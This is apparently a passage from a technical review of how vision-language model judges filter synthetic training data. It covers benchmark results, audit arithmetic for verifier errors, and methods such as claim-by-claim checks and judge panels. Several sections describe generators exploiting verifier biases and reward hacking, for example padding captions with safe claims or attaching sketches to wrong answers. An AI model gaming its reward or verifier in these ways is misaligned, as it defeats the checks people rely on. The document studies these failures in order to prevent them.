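| ScienceQA (science questions) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 71.8 |
| OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 57.0 | 54.3 | 61.3 |

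Training on the synthetic questions gave better results than training on the real ones on two of three benchmarks. It also gave better results than training on similar amounts of data from four other synthetic datasets. With 125,000 samples, for example, accuracy on OK-VQA was 61.1%, against 49.4% for ALLaVA. But the new questions were based on mistakes on the training sets of the same benchmarks, which is an advantage unrelated to filtering. No model was trained on the accepted and rejected samples together, so the results show that the whole pipeline works but not that the judge contributed.

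Replacing GPT-4o with Qwen2-VL-7B, a much smaller open model, also produced useful data. The gain on OK-VQA fell from 10 points to 3.5, but the gain on InfoVQA rose from 2.7 to 7.0. The replacement changed how the questions were written as well as how they were filtered, so we can't tell from these results which model was the better judge.

### Losses behind an average gain

Average scores support filtering fairly strongly. All three comparisons of verified and unverified synthetic data favoured verification, and in two of them unverified data left the model no better than before, or slightly worse. A developer who has already generated the data and can't check it by hand seems better off using a reasonable verifier than none. But a model's average score can stay level or rise while the model gets worse at a particular skill.

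Average accuracy can hide a loss on one kind of question, as it did with the DFN filter. With eight worked examples, DFN's average was 47.4%, the same as without filtering. Accuracy rose from 58.6% to 61.5% on general questions about photographs and from 41.0% to 43.9% on questions about text in images, but fell from 51.5% to 45.9% on VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people. The loss may not be stable, since DFN did slightly better than unfiltered data on VizWiz with zero or four examples.

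Two filters can also produce models with almost the same average score but very different scores on rare categories. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP models on scraped captions selected by each filter and tested them on 38 datasets. The average was 34.3% with UniFilter and 34.5% with DFN, compared with 25.7% without filtering. On a test of pet breeds, the UniFilter model scored 38.0% and the DFN model 52.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that DFN's own training data included many breed names, and that filters built on VLMs may score fluent, readable captions higher, which would fit UniFilter's better results at matching images with captions. Both explanations are guesses, but VLM judges are known to overrate fluent text.

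A stricter filter doesn't always produce a better model either. When Wang and colleagues kept the best 15% of captions instead of the best 30%, a VLM trained on them did worse on all five question-answering datasets, by 1.4 to 4.2 points. They attribute this to lower diversity. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one with fewer captions also repeated more of them.

In *SynthRL*, adding verified synthetic questions to about 8,000 original ones raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 58.0%. When Wu and colleagues divided the test questions by difficulty, they found gains of 1.7 points on medium questions and 1.6 on hard ones, but a loss of 0.5 on easy ones. In the experiment with 4,000 original questions, adding the synthetic ones raised accuracy from 56.5% to 57.2%, but using them to replace the questions they came from lowered it to 56.1%.

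*Learning from Reasoning Failures* reports the largest drop in accuracy, which occurred when LLaVA was trained further on 124,000 synthetic samples without its original training data. Its accuracy rose from 26.4% to 32.4% on InfoVQA and from 70.8% to 73.2% on ScienceQA, but fell from 57.1% to 45.8% on OK-VQA. The verifier's errors are probably not the main cause. Further training on 9,000 real OK-VQA questions lowered the score more, to 41.1%, and the same synthetic data raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's OK-VQA score from 42.4% to 53.0%. A drop on one benchmark therefore doesn't prove that the verifier accepted bad data.

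None of the three comparisons of verified and unverified synthetic data reports a dedicated hallucination test, although unsupported claims are the errors VLM judges are most likely to miss. The closest evidence comes from experiments that had no unfiltered set for comparison. LLaVA's score on one hallucination benchmark rose from 40.6 to 47.4 when its training included the data built from its failures. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see absent objects, rose only from 86.8 to 87.2. After fine-tuning, UniFilter's model scored 83.2 on POPE and DFN's scored 82.9, even though their average accuracy on visual questions differed by 3.1 points. Better answers to visual questions therefore don't guarantee a similar improvement in grounding.

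## How can a verifier's errors be measured before training?

Before training, developers can have people check some of the candidates to see whether the verifier lets the wrong samples through, which is faster and cheaper than training a model to find out. *VisionFoundry* reports such a check, but its sample contained too few faulty candidates to compare one kind of error with another.

### Labelling accepted and rejected captions

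Suppose a generator writes 10,000 captions and the verifier accepts 8,000. People label 400 random accepted captions and 400 random rejected ones, mixed together so that the labelers can't tell which is which. They find errors in 48 of the accepted captions, or 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 15%. At that rate, the 8,000 accepted captions would include about 960 faulty ones.

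The accepted captions alone can't reveal false rejections, because every valid caption that the verifier wrongly rejected is among the other 2,000. If those were all faulty, the false rejection rate would be zero and the false acceptance rate 32%. If they were all valid, the rates would be 22% and 100%. Suppose people find that 120 of the 400 rejected captions are valid, which implies about 600 valid and 1,400 faulty captions among the 2,000. Then

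false acceptance rate = 960 / (960 + 1,400) = 41%

false rejection rate = 600 / (600 + 7,040) = 8%

The next step is to look for bias. Suppose 20 of the 48 errors fall among the 80 most detailed accepted captions. The error rate is then 25% for those captions and about 9% for the other 320, a difference that isn't visible in the average of 12%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 to 26 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

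This is a sign of verifier bias but not yet proof, since the generator may simply make more mistakes when it writes more detail. The rejected sample can separate the two explanations. Suppose 60 of the 400 rejected captions are equally detailed, and 40 of those 60 are faulty. Scaled up to all 10,000 captions, the results are:

| Captions | Faulty and accepted | Faulty and rejected | False acceptance rate |
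|---|---|---|---|
| Most detailed | 400 | 200 | 67% |
| All others | 560 | 1,200 | 32% |
| Total | 960 | 1,400 | 41% |

The verifier is twice as likely to accept a faulty caption if it is detailed. If about 580 of the 1,400 faulty captions it rejected had been detailed, the false acceptance rate would have been about 41% for both detailed and other captions, and the extra errors would have come from the generator.

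Developers should choose the features to compare before they see the labels. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant features at the usual 5% level can expect one to look important by chance. Length, detail, language, printed text and the presence of an explanation are sensible choices, given the biases that earlier studies found. Rare groups need their own samples, because 400 random captions will include only about eight from a group that makes up 2% of the data.

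### Blank and swapped images

A second test needs few human labels. The developer runs the verifier again on the same captions, first with a black image and then with a different photograph, and counts how many verdicts change. If the verifier accepts 320 of 400 captions with the right images and still accepts 240 of those 320 with black ones, three-quarters of its acceptances don't depend on what the image shows. MM-JudgeBias found very large differences between judges on such tests, so developers should test the exact model, prompt and cut-off they plan to use.

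Pairing a caption with a random photograph tests only whether the verifier detects a gross mismatch. Pairing it with a similar photograph is a harder test. If a caption mentions a kettle and the verifier accepts it for a different kitchen that has no kettle, the verifier may be relying on what kitchens usually contain. Some captions will fit both kitchens, so people have to check the ones that the verifier accepts after the swap. A verifier that passes this test could still miss a wrong count.

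### Tracking the pass rate and accuracy together

An audit describes one verifier with one generator, so developers have to repeat it when the generator changes. The pass rate alone is ambiguous, because it depends on both:

pass rate = g × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − g) × false acceptance rate

Here g is the share of the generator's captions that are valid (76% in the example). Suppose a new version of the generator raises the pass rate from 80% to 85%. The table shows two possible explanations, both with the same false rejection rate as before.

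| What changed | Valid captions written | False acceptance rate | Faulty share of accepted captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator makes fewer mistakes | 86% | 41% | 7% |
| The verifier misses more of the mistakes | 76% | 62% | 17% |

Labelling another 400 accepted captions would easily distinguish 7% from 17%, but to detect a rise from 12% to 14% reliably, people would have to label about 4,400 accepted captions from each version. In reinforcement learning, the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate serves a similar purpose by measuring failures among responses whose scores have risen.

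A pass rate can rise while accuracy on some material falls. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on its own verdicts. For captions, they planted errors in one of two texts and kept the judge's reasoning only if the judge preferred the unaltered text whichever text came first. Across all tasks, the share of data that passed rose from 19% to 43% over four rounds. But the judge's accuracy fell from 58% to 52% on a set of real captions that people had labelled, while rising from 54% to 64% on another set of responses.

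Lin and colleagues suggest that the first set had more varied images than the training data. The judge may also have become better at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting natural ones. Their human check compared the quality of the judge's earlier and later reasoning on only 20 examples. The later reasoning was better in 55% of them and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

### How the public benchmarks are built

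Public benchmarks with thousands of labelled responses offer a way to compare verifiers, but a benchmark score does not replace an audit. These benchmarks consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a verifier's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it ranks the correct response higher.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected 1,250 preference pairs for *VL-RewardBench*, about 60% of which test for hallucinations. For general and hallucination questions, they had four small VLMs judge pairs from existing datasets and kept only the pairs that all four got wrong. People then checked the labels and removed ambiguous cases, which reduced 3,785 pairs to 932. For the other 318 pairs, commercial models answered questions from two reasoning benchmarks, GPT-4o drafted the preference labels, and people checked them. Annotators took about 65 seconds per example in the first group, so labelling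 the 800 captions in the audit at that speed would take about 14 hours.

Because of this selection, a low score on VL-RewardBench doesn't mean a high error rate on ordinary data. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy at launch, 67.2%, but Gemini models exceeded 95% on randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B scored only 28.3%, far below chance, but it was one of the four models whose mistakes determined which pairs to include.

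*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) has 5,211 pairs of answers on six subjects, including knowledge, reasoning and safety. Three people judged each pair of long general answers. For knowledge and mathematics questions, the researchers sampled ten answers from one model and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Using the same model kept differences in style small. The best judge models scored 72% at launch.

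Its successor, *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), tests verifiers mainly on generated images. It has 1,000 pairs each for image generation, image editing, mixed sequences of text and images, and visual reasoning. For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues removed easy pairs, on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine VLM judges agreed, then had three people rate the rest. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3%, GPT-5 72.2% and the best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, 64.6%.

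Scores on the two older benchmarks have risen considerably. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.5% on VL-RewardBench and an improvement of about 9% over the previous best result on Multimodal RewardBench. Some of the gain on VL-RewardBench may come from the reward model's training data, part of which was drawn from four of the preference datasets that supplied the benchmark's pairs. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping samples, but a reward model can still learn how a dataset's rejected answers tend to be worded.

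The same verifier's scores can also vary widely between benchmarks. *MSRL* (2026) reports category averages for Qwen3-VL-8B of 51.7% on VL-RewardBench and 73.5% on Multimodal RewardBench. The model scores 59.3% on the latter's successor. In Bhatnagar's experiment, its false acceptance rate was almost twice as high for one set of generated images as for another, which none of the three benchmark scores would have shown.

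### Do benchmark scores predict which verifier selects better?

Two of the benchmark studies found that judges with higher benchmark scores tend to select better answers. Li, Wei and colleagues had six judges choose among eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge. Judges with higher VL-RewardBench scores improved accuracy more, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91 for the two models that generated the answers. GPT-4o's selections raised one model's accuracy from 35.7% to 52.5%.

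The correlation of 0.91 is based on only six judges, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.99. MMMU-Pro also supplied some of the benchmark's questions, and a judge that can answer such questions itself has an advantage in both tests. Hu and colleagues removed shared pairs to avoid one such overlap before running a similar experiment with seven judges and four tasks. They found correlations above 0.8 for every task and generator.

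Li, Fan and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for small reward models built on frozen VLMs. A higher benchmark rank did not predict better selection, and their best caption selector scored lower than its predecessor on every reward benchmark, including VL-RewardBench. They also trained two reward models on different parts of one set of altered captions, one with alterations that CLIP could detect and one with alterations it missed. The two models had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations.

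The studies probably disagree because the first two compared whole VLMs of very different ability, while Li, Fan and colleagues compared reward models that differed mainly in their training pairs. A benchmark can therefore help a developer avoid a weak judge, but it is unreliable for comparing the biases of two similar verifiers. All three comparisons measured the selected outputs, not the performance of a VLM trained on them.

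### Why accuracy on pairs may not carry over to filtering

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still filter badly, because a filter compares each score with a cut-off rather than with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Suppose a model scores a valid caption of a photograph 0.9 and a faulty one 0.7, and scores a valid caption of a chart 0.4 and a faulty one 0.2. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But with a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts both captions of the photograph and rejects both captions of the chart, so its false acceptance rate and false rejection rate are both 50%.

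Best-of-n selection has no fixed cut-off, but the verifier has to score the best candidate above all the others. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) lists the reward model Skywork-VL-Reward at 74.2% on the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench and 52.9% on another benchmark, where it had to find the best of four responses. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. The two benchmarks also use different questions, so the drop doesn't come only from the number of choices.

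Candidates from one generator also tend to be more alike than answers from different models. Hu and colleagues found that the best judges agreed with people less often on pairs from the same model than on pairs from different models in all three generation tasks. For image generation, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of pairs from different models and 70.4% of pairs from the same model. They found no consistent gap in visual reasoning.

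A generator trained on a verifier's scores can move towards whatever the verifier overrates, while the benchmark's responses stay fixed. In the visual reasoning task, some responses include a sketch or other image with the text. When only one of the two responses had an image, GPT-5 agreed with people 88.2% of the time if they preferred that one, but 38.9% if they preferred the text-only one. Its average score depends on how often each case occurs. A generator that learned to attach a sketch to every wrong answer could make the case where people prefer the text-only response far more common than it is in the benchmark.

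A benchmark may contain no examples of the exploit. The faulty verifier that accepted any answer containing the word "python" would have scored perfectly on arithmetic answers that never used the word.

Verifiers can also become outdated as generators improve. ImageReward agreed with people on 65.1% of its own test comparisons but on only 54.0% of the image-generation pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues suggest that newer images differ from those the older reward models were trained on, but they also removed easy pairs, which probably explains part of the drop.

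### When the oracle is wrong

An audit also depends on the quality of its labels. In pilot tests, Yasunaga and colleagues found that all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. Some had flagged details that the image couldn't settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Agreement rose to 75% after new instructions told annotators to look for major errors and omissions. But the instructions also changed what counted as an error. A very general caption could now fail for leaving too much out, while a small false detail might pass. An audit for unsupported content should therefore have annotators check each claim individually and record omissions separately.

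Hu and colleagues discarded about half of their annotated pairs from the generation tasks, including those where people disagreed or had no clear preference. Agreement on the remaining pairs was about 95%. A filter has to accept or reject the ambiguous cases that a benchmark can leave out, so an audit should report them as a separate category.

Annotators' mistakes can change the result as much as sampling error. Suppose they again find errors in 12% of accepted captions. If they missed a fifth of the faulty captions but never flagged a valid one, the true rate is 15%. If they caught every faulty caption but wrongly flagged 5% of the valid ones, it is about 7%. Labelling more captions in the same way wouldn't correct either mistake. If annotators also miss more errors in detailed captions than in short ones, the audit will understate any bias the verifier has toward detailed captions.

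A known correct answer is a more objective standard, but it covers only the final answer. When experts read the reasoning behind correct answers for Multimodal RewardBench, they found flaws that led Yasunaga and colleagues to remove 40% of the samples. A judge can also reach a correct verdict through flawed reasoning. In an example from Lin, Hu and colleagues, a judge picked the correct response because of its style and didn't notice a transcription error in the other one.

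A stronger model can label far more candidates than people can, but Zhang and colleagues argue that its verdicts are unreliable if it can't answer the question itself, so they gave their judge, GPT-5.2, a reference answer for each question. A pipeline that writes new captions for unlabelled photographs has no reference answers to give a judge.

The stronger model may also miss some of the same errors as the verifier. If it overlooked half of the 960 faulty captions that the verifier had accepted, the measured error rate would be 6% instead of 12%. A developer can check for this by having people label a random sample of the captions that the stronger model judged, including those that both models accepted. If people checked only the captions on which the models disagreed, they would not see the errors that both had missed.

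## What makes a verifier harder to exploit?

An audit may show that a verifier accepts too many detailed captions with invented objects, but it doesn't repair the verifier. Reweighting preference pairs, adding a second reward and setting quotas for rare scenes each correct one kind of error. Developers can also give the verifier better evidence, split its task into smaller questions, train it on different examples or compute the answer without it. All of these methods leave some errors, and researchers have tested few of them as filters for training data.

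### Giving the verifier more facts

A reward model built from a weak VLM tends to miss the objects that the VLM hallucinates. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA on scores from a reward model built from a fine-tuned LLaVA. The reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinated content, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced longer answers that were no more truthful.

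To reduce reward exploitation, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model text about each image, either five human-written captions for ordinary photographs or three written explanations for questions that need outside knowledge. The reward model received this text during both training and scoring. If a caption mentions biscuits and none of the five human captions mentions food, the mismatch is grounds for a lower score. They also deducted points for long answers and for wrong answers to questions with a known solution.

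| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | LLaVA-Bench (general quality) | MMHal-Bench (truthfulness, 0 to 6) | POPE (absent objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| With ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4 | 1.8 | 82.7 |
| With facts and deductions | 94.1 | 2.1 | 81.5 |

The gain in truthfulness is small, was measured on 96 questions, and may be partly due to the penalties. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench, so the length penalty alone could have raised the score.

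Sun and colleagues also tried the improved reward model as a filter. They removed 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's synthetic training data and fine-tuned a model on the rest. Scores on LLaVA-Bench were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2, against 81.0 for the original LLaVA, and hallucination scores hardly changed. They suspect that the reward model was still too weak, and that a model can't learn to recognise its own mistakes from a filtered dataset because none of the examples are marked as wrong.

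Five captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, so a reward model may treat a correct detail as a hallucination. The method also needs human captions, which a pipeline for new photographs doesn't have.

### Vision tools and several judges

Later pipelines get facts about the image from software. *VERITAS* (Xu, Zeng and Chen, 2025) ran an image tagger and a text reader over the images of about 96,000 training samples. Three judges, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Doubao-1.5-pro, received the tags and text along with the image, question and answer, and each scored the answer from 0 to 5. The pipeline combined the three scores and had each judge rewrite the answer. A small judge, trained to reproduce the combined scores, then picked the best of the original and the three rewrites.

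Xu, Zeng and Chen fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on several versions of the data:

| Version of the data | OCR-VQA (reading text) | MM-Vet (open questions) | POPE (absent objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.8 | 50.8 | 88.0 |
| Rewritten, one judge without tools | 60.4 | 50.8 | 84.8 |
| Rewritten, one judge with tools | 70.6 | 50.8 | 85.5 |
| Rewritten, three judges with tools | 72.1 | 57.1 | 87.9 |
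| Filtered by three judges, no rewriting | 71.9 | 52.6 | 87.4 |

The tools helped most where the judge had to read text. With a single judge, they added ten points on OCR-VQA. Extra judges helped more on open questions. Filtering alone, which removed nearly half the samples, produced almost all of the gain on OCR-VQA. This is encouraging for filters, but the filtered data was not compared with a random subset of similar size, and such a large gain may partly reflect a change in the style of the remaining answers. No version improved the POPE score, so the pipeline did not make the model less likely to claim that it saw absent objects.

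The panel works best if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each judge's score is the true quality plus a bias b that all three share, plus an error of its own. Averaging the three scores cuts the variance of the individual errors to a third but leaves b unchanged. The derivation in *VERITAS* assumes b is zero. The tools can also create a shared error. If a tool misreads a price on a receipt, all three judges receive the wrong price as evidence.

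*VERITAS* gives more weight to judges that stay close to the panel's average, which can make a shared bias worse. Suppose two judges make the same error on every sample, the third is always right, and the error varies as much as true quality does. The accurate judge is twice as far from the average as each of the other two. The paper's formula gives it about 15% of the weight, compared with 33% in a simple average.

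Another side effect of the combination is that it rescales the scores so that every source dataset has about the same average. Much as a quota would, this keeps a judge that is too strict about charts from rejecting too many correct chart answers. But if most chart answers really are wrong, a single cut-off will now accept too many of them.

### Checking one claim at a time

A judge that gives a whole caption one score can overlook a false detail among several true ones. A claim-by-claim check splits the caption into small statements, turns each into a question and has a VLM answer it from the image. For the kitchen photograph, the caption "Two mugs stand beside an open silver laptop, with a plate of biscuits on the left" would yield questions such as "Are there two mugs?" and "Is the laptop open?"

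| Question | Answer from the image |
|---|---|
| Are there two mugs? | yes |
| Is the laptop open? | yes |
| Is the laptop silver? | yes |
| Are the mugs beside the laptop? | yes |
| Is there a plate of biscuits? | no |
| Is the plate on the left? | no |

Four of the six claims pass. The pipeline can reject the caption, or it can delete the part about the biscuits and keep a mostly valid sample.

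*TIFA* (2023) applies the idea to generated images. Its questions come from the prompt, and a VLM answers them from the image. The benchmark has 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts, all screened in advance by a question-answering model. If the prompt asks for two mugs and a laptop, an image that also contains biscuits can pass because no question covers them. When questions are drawn from a caption instead, they can't reveal what the caption leaves out.

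*RLAIF-V* (2024) uses a divide-and-conquer check of this kind, with open models as labellers, to build preference pairs. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (2025) trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs with DPO, and the share of the model's descriptions with an invented object fell from 53.6% to 32.0%. This result covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't show how much splitting responses into claims contributed. In *RLAIF-V*'s own tests, adding human corrections or rule-based feedback improved models further, which suggests that the claim checks had missed something. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses comparisons of visual claims in reinforcement learning for captions.

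How a pipeline combines the answers can create new weaknesses. One rule accepts a caption only if every claim passes. If the VLM wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a correct caption with six claims passes 74% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. The rule therefore discards many long, accurate captions. Another rule scores the share of claims that pass. A generator can exploit it by adding safe statements, such as that the picture shows a table. Four of these would raise the score of the earlier caption from 67% to 80% without removing the biscuits. Counting the failed claims removes that incentive but favours captions that make very few claims.

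The individual questions are easier than judging a whole caption, but a VLM can still answer them from what kitchens usually contain.

### Answers that a program can compute

A program can check answers about some images without a judge. If it draws a bar chart from a table with 35 visitors in May and 42 in June, it can also compute that June had seven more, and reject an answer of nine however fluent the explanation. The same works for a form filled in from a database record, or a scene rendered from a list of objects and positions. In self-play tests by Heakl and colleagues, computing the answers with fixed programs produced clear gains, while majority voting produced almost none.

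However, the program computes its answers from the underlying data and doesn't check what the picture shows. If the chart cuts off the label for June, or one object completely hides another, the computed answer is correct but the image doesn't support it. Comparing final answers also leaves the reasoning unchecked. The method covers only questions that someone has written a program for, so it can't judge a free description of an ordinary photograph. A model that does well on rendered charts may also still struggle with scanned ones.

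Rendered images also help in testing a verifier, because the tester can plant errors of known size. Xu, Zeng and Chen took 500 images from CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes of simple shapes, and altered about two-thirds of the correct answers by swapping attributes or changing counts and colours. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.82, the same as on ordinary data. For a small judge trained to imitate GPT-4o's scores and explanations, the correlation fell from 0.69 on ordinary data to 0.31 on CLEVR, so a trained judge can look reliable on the kind of data it learned from and still fail on simple coloured shapes. For the small judge that *VERITAS* trained by reinforcement learning, the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.63.

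### Making visual evidence a condition

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, a bonus for mentioning visible objects didn't reduce reward hacking, because a response could earn the bonus without using those objects. In *Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead counted a correct answer only if the model had read the image correctly. They developed this method, called PEARL, after finding that ordinary GRPO reduced a VLM's reasoning errors on visual mathematics but left its perception errors almost unchanged.

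For each training question, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the image, such as the value of an angle, with short answers that a rule can compare. The model then answers the checklist five times. Its average score, R, has three uses:

1. If R is zero, the model skips the reasoning question.
2. Otherwise, training multiplies the advantages of its reasoning responses by R or 0.5, whichever is smaller.
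3. The checklist answers also earn a reward of their own, with a weight of 0.1.

The condition is easy to meet. With four questions and five attempts at each, one correct answer in 20 is enough to continue, though it shrinks the update to a twentieth of its normal size. A model that gets half the checklist right receives the same weight as one that gets everything right. The factor is also the same for all responses to a question, so a response that reads the diagram correctly earns the same credit as one that reaches the right answer from a misread angle.

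For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy on six benchmarks of visual reasoning rose as Zhang, Qiu and colleagues added the parts one after another:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on final answers | 44.2 |
| With a separate reward for the checklist | 45.8 |
| With a changed choice of training samples and no penalty for leaving the original model | 46.7 |
| With the condition and the scaling | 47.9 |

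The last step added 1.2 points, less than the separate reward did. In another test, with the weight of the separate reward set to zero, accuracy was 44.8. If that run kept the rest of the method, the condition helped little by itself, and the model also had to practise reading images. Longer checklists, with more questions based on full image descriptions, didn't help either, giving an accuracy of 45.5.

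PEARL trains a model rather than filtering a dataset, but a filtering pipeline could use the same idea by keeping a reasoning trace only when the generator also answers the checklist correctly. The pipeline would need correct checklist answers to compare against, and PEARL gets its answers from another VLM.

### Judges trained on planted errors

If general VLMs are poor judges, developers can train better judges. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues) fine-tuned an open VLM on about 113,000 judgments. About 73,000 are scores from GPT-4o, and the rest are preference pairs from existing datasets, to which GPT-4o added reasons. *MR. Judge* (Pi, Bai and colleagues, 2025) had a VLM plant errors in good answers and trained the judge to pick the original from two to four candidates. Lin, Hu and colleagues trained their judge on its own correct verdicts, without a stronger model or human labels.

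The table shows accuracy on VL-RewardBench. The average gives equal weight to the benchmark's three categories, two of which are shown.

| Judge | Average | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 50.6 | 45.5 | 58.7 |
| MR. Judge-7B | 71.1 | 83.2 | 61.4 |
| Lin, Hu and colleagues, before training | 38.3 | 30.4 | 54.9 |
| Lin, Hu and colleagues, after four rounds | 53.8 | 51.4 | 59.6 |

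Lin, Hu and colleagues report a rise in overall accuracy from 0.38 to 0.51. That is a real improvement on difficult pairs, but guessing would give 0.50. Pi and colleagues also list a higher average for the untrained model, 43.7%, which would make the gain about 10 points instead of 15.

A judge trained on synthetic preferences can inherit the fault it should catch in at least three ways. First, the "good" answer may already contain the fault. Suppose the original caption includes the invented biscuits, and the step that plants errors changes the mugs to glasses. Both versions mention biscuits, and the judge learns to prefer a caption that contains them. Pi and colleagues argue that the original only has to be better than the altered copy. This is enough for ranking, but a filter has to decide whether the original is acceptable.

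Selection adds to the problem when the judge supplies its own training data. Lin, Hu and colleagues keep only the pairs that the judge already gets right, so errors it can't detect never enter the training set. For questions with short answers, they use majority answers, which have the same weakness as in self-play. Majority answers still produced better judges than the datasets' true answers did, partly because more pairs passed the selection, but some of the advantage remained when the amounts of data were equal.

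The explanations can be faulty as well. For *MR. Judge*, a text-only model wrote the sample reasoning from a description of the image and a hint about which answer was best. A cleaning step then removed mentions of the hint and replaced "image description" with "image". The judge therefore learned from reasoning that described visual checks the text-only model could not have made. Adding this reasoning still raised the judge's accuracy on all pairs from 72.7% to 75.5%.

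*LLaVA-Critic*'s pairs include 25,000 from VLFeedback and 5,700 from RLHF-V, two datasets in which Li, Wen and colleagues could predict most labels from the text alone. This may help explain why a black image hardly changed the judgments of its largest version in MM-JudgeBias. Its developers report that its feedback improved a VLM more than feedback from Sun and colleagues' reward model did, so a judge with this weakness can still be the better choice.

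Trained judges can select better answers too. When *MR. Judge* chose among four answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MM-Vet score rose from 64.0 to 67.8. But training on planted errors doesn't guarantee better selection. The reward model that Li, Fan and colleagues trained on altered captions chose captions no better than chance.

### Rejected answers written without the image

Planted errors often leave traces in the wording. Zhang, Tang and colleagues instead made rejected answers by masking the image and having LLaVA-1.5-7B answer from the question alone. For a photograph of a polar bear, the model might answer that the bear is brown, because most bears are. The answer is fluent and plausible, and only the image shows that it is wrong. The team made a second set by masking the question, which produced irrelevant descriptions, and added both sets to the pairs from *RLAIF-V* to create RLAIF-V-Bias.

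Some of these answers are correct by luck, as when the photograph does show a brown bear. The pair then teaches the model to avoid a true answer. To limit the damage, Zhang, Tang and colleagues replaced the DPO loss for these pairs with

L = (1 − pᑫ) / q

Here p is the probability that the model's current preferences assign to the intended choice, and q lies between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the ordinary −log p. The gradient is proportional to pᑫ(1 − p). If the intended choice has a low probability, such as p = 0.05, the pair has a twentieth of its ordinary influence at q = 1. This protects against wrong labels but also weakens correct pairs that are hard for the model, so the method adjusts q during training.

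| Model | Training | Resistance to language priors | Descriptions with an invented object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO on *RLAIF-V* | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | New loss on RLAIF-V-Bias | 44.0 | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | DPO on *RLAIF-V* | 21.2 | 25.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | New loss on RLAIF-V-Bias | 25.1 | 23.7% |

The larger model gained much less. It trained for one pass over the data instead of four, and on wrong answers written by the smaller model. With the same amount of data as *RLAIF-V*, the smaller model still scored 40.9 on resistance to language priors, so the extra data explains little of the improvement.

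These experiments trained a VLM rather than a verifier. The same pairs should also work for training a reward model, because wording alone would rarely show whether "brown bear" or "white bear" is correct. But answers written without an image may be vaguer or more cautious than the preferred ones, which would give the reward model a new shortcut. Training a text-only reward model on the pairs would show whether this shortcut exists.

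### A verifier independent of the generator or calibrated to it?

A verifier may be harder to exploit if it is unrelated to the model being trained, because related models tend to miss the same mistakes. If two verifiers each accept 30% of faulty captions and their errors are independent, only 9% get past both, but if they accept the same faulty captions, 30% do. Koyama and colleagues found favouritism within some model families, so choosing a model with a different name does not guarantee independence. In Bhatnagar's experiment, an object detector caught far more of the wrong images than a second VLM did, although it also rejected more correct ones.

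Calibrating a verifier to its generator may help because an unrelated verifier may be good at finding mistakes that the generator doesn't make. In tests by Li, Fan and colleagues, the best caption selector had learned from the generator's own successes and failures. Results for *RLAIF-V* also suggest that calibration helps. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that 8.5% of descriptions included an invented object after repeated rounds of feedback, compared with 32.0% after training once on the fixed dataset, though they warn that the two results aren't directly comparable. A question's difficulty also depends on the model answering it. In *SynthRL*, questions checked by the model that would learn from them were more useful than questions checked by a stronger one.

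A verifier can be trained on the current generator's outputs while its labels come from people, a program or an unrelated model. It needs fresh labels whenever the generator starts to make new kinds of mistake. A caption's truth doesn't depend on which model will learn from it, and *RLAIF-V* found that feedback collected for one model also made others more truthful. A question's difficulty does depend on the learner, so it is sensible to use the model in training to judge difficulty but risky to use it to judge truth.
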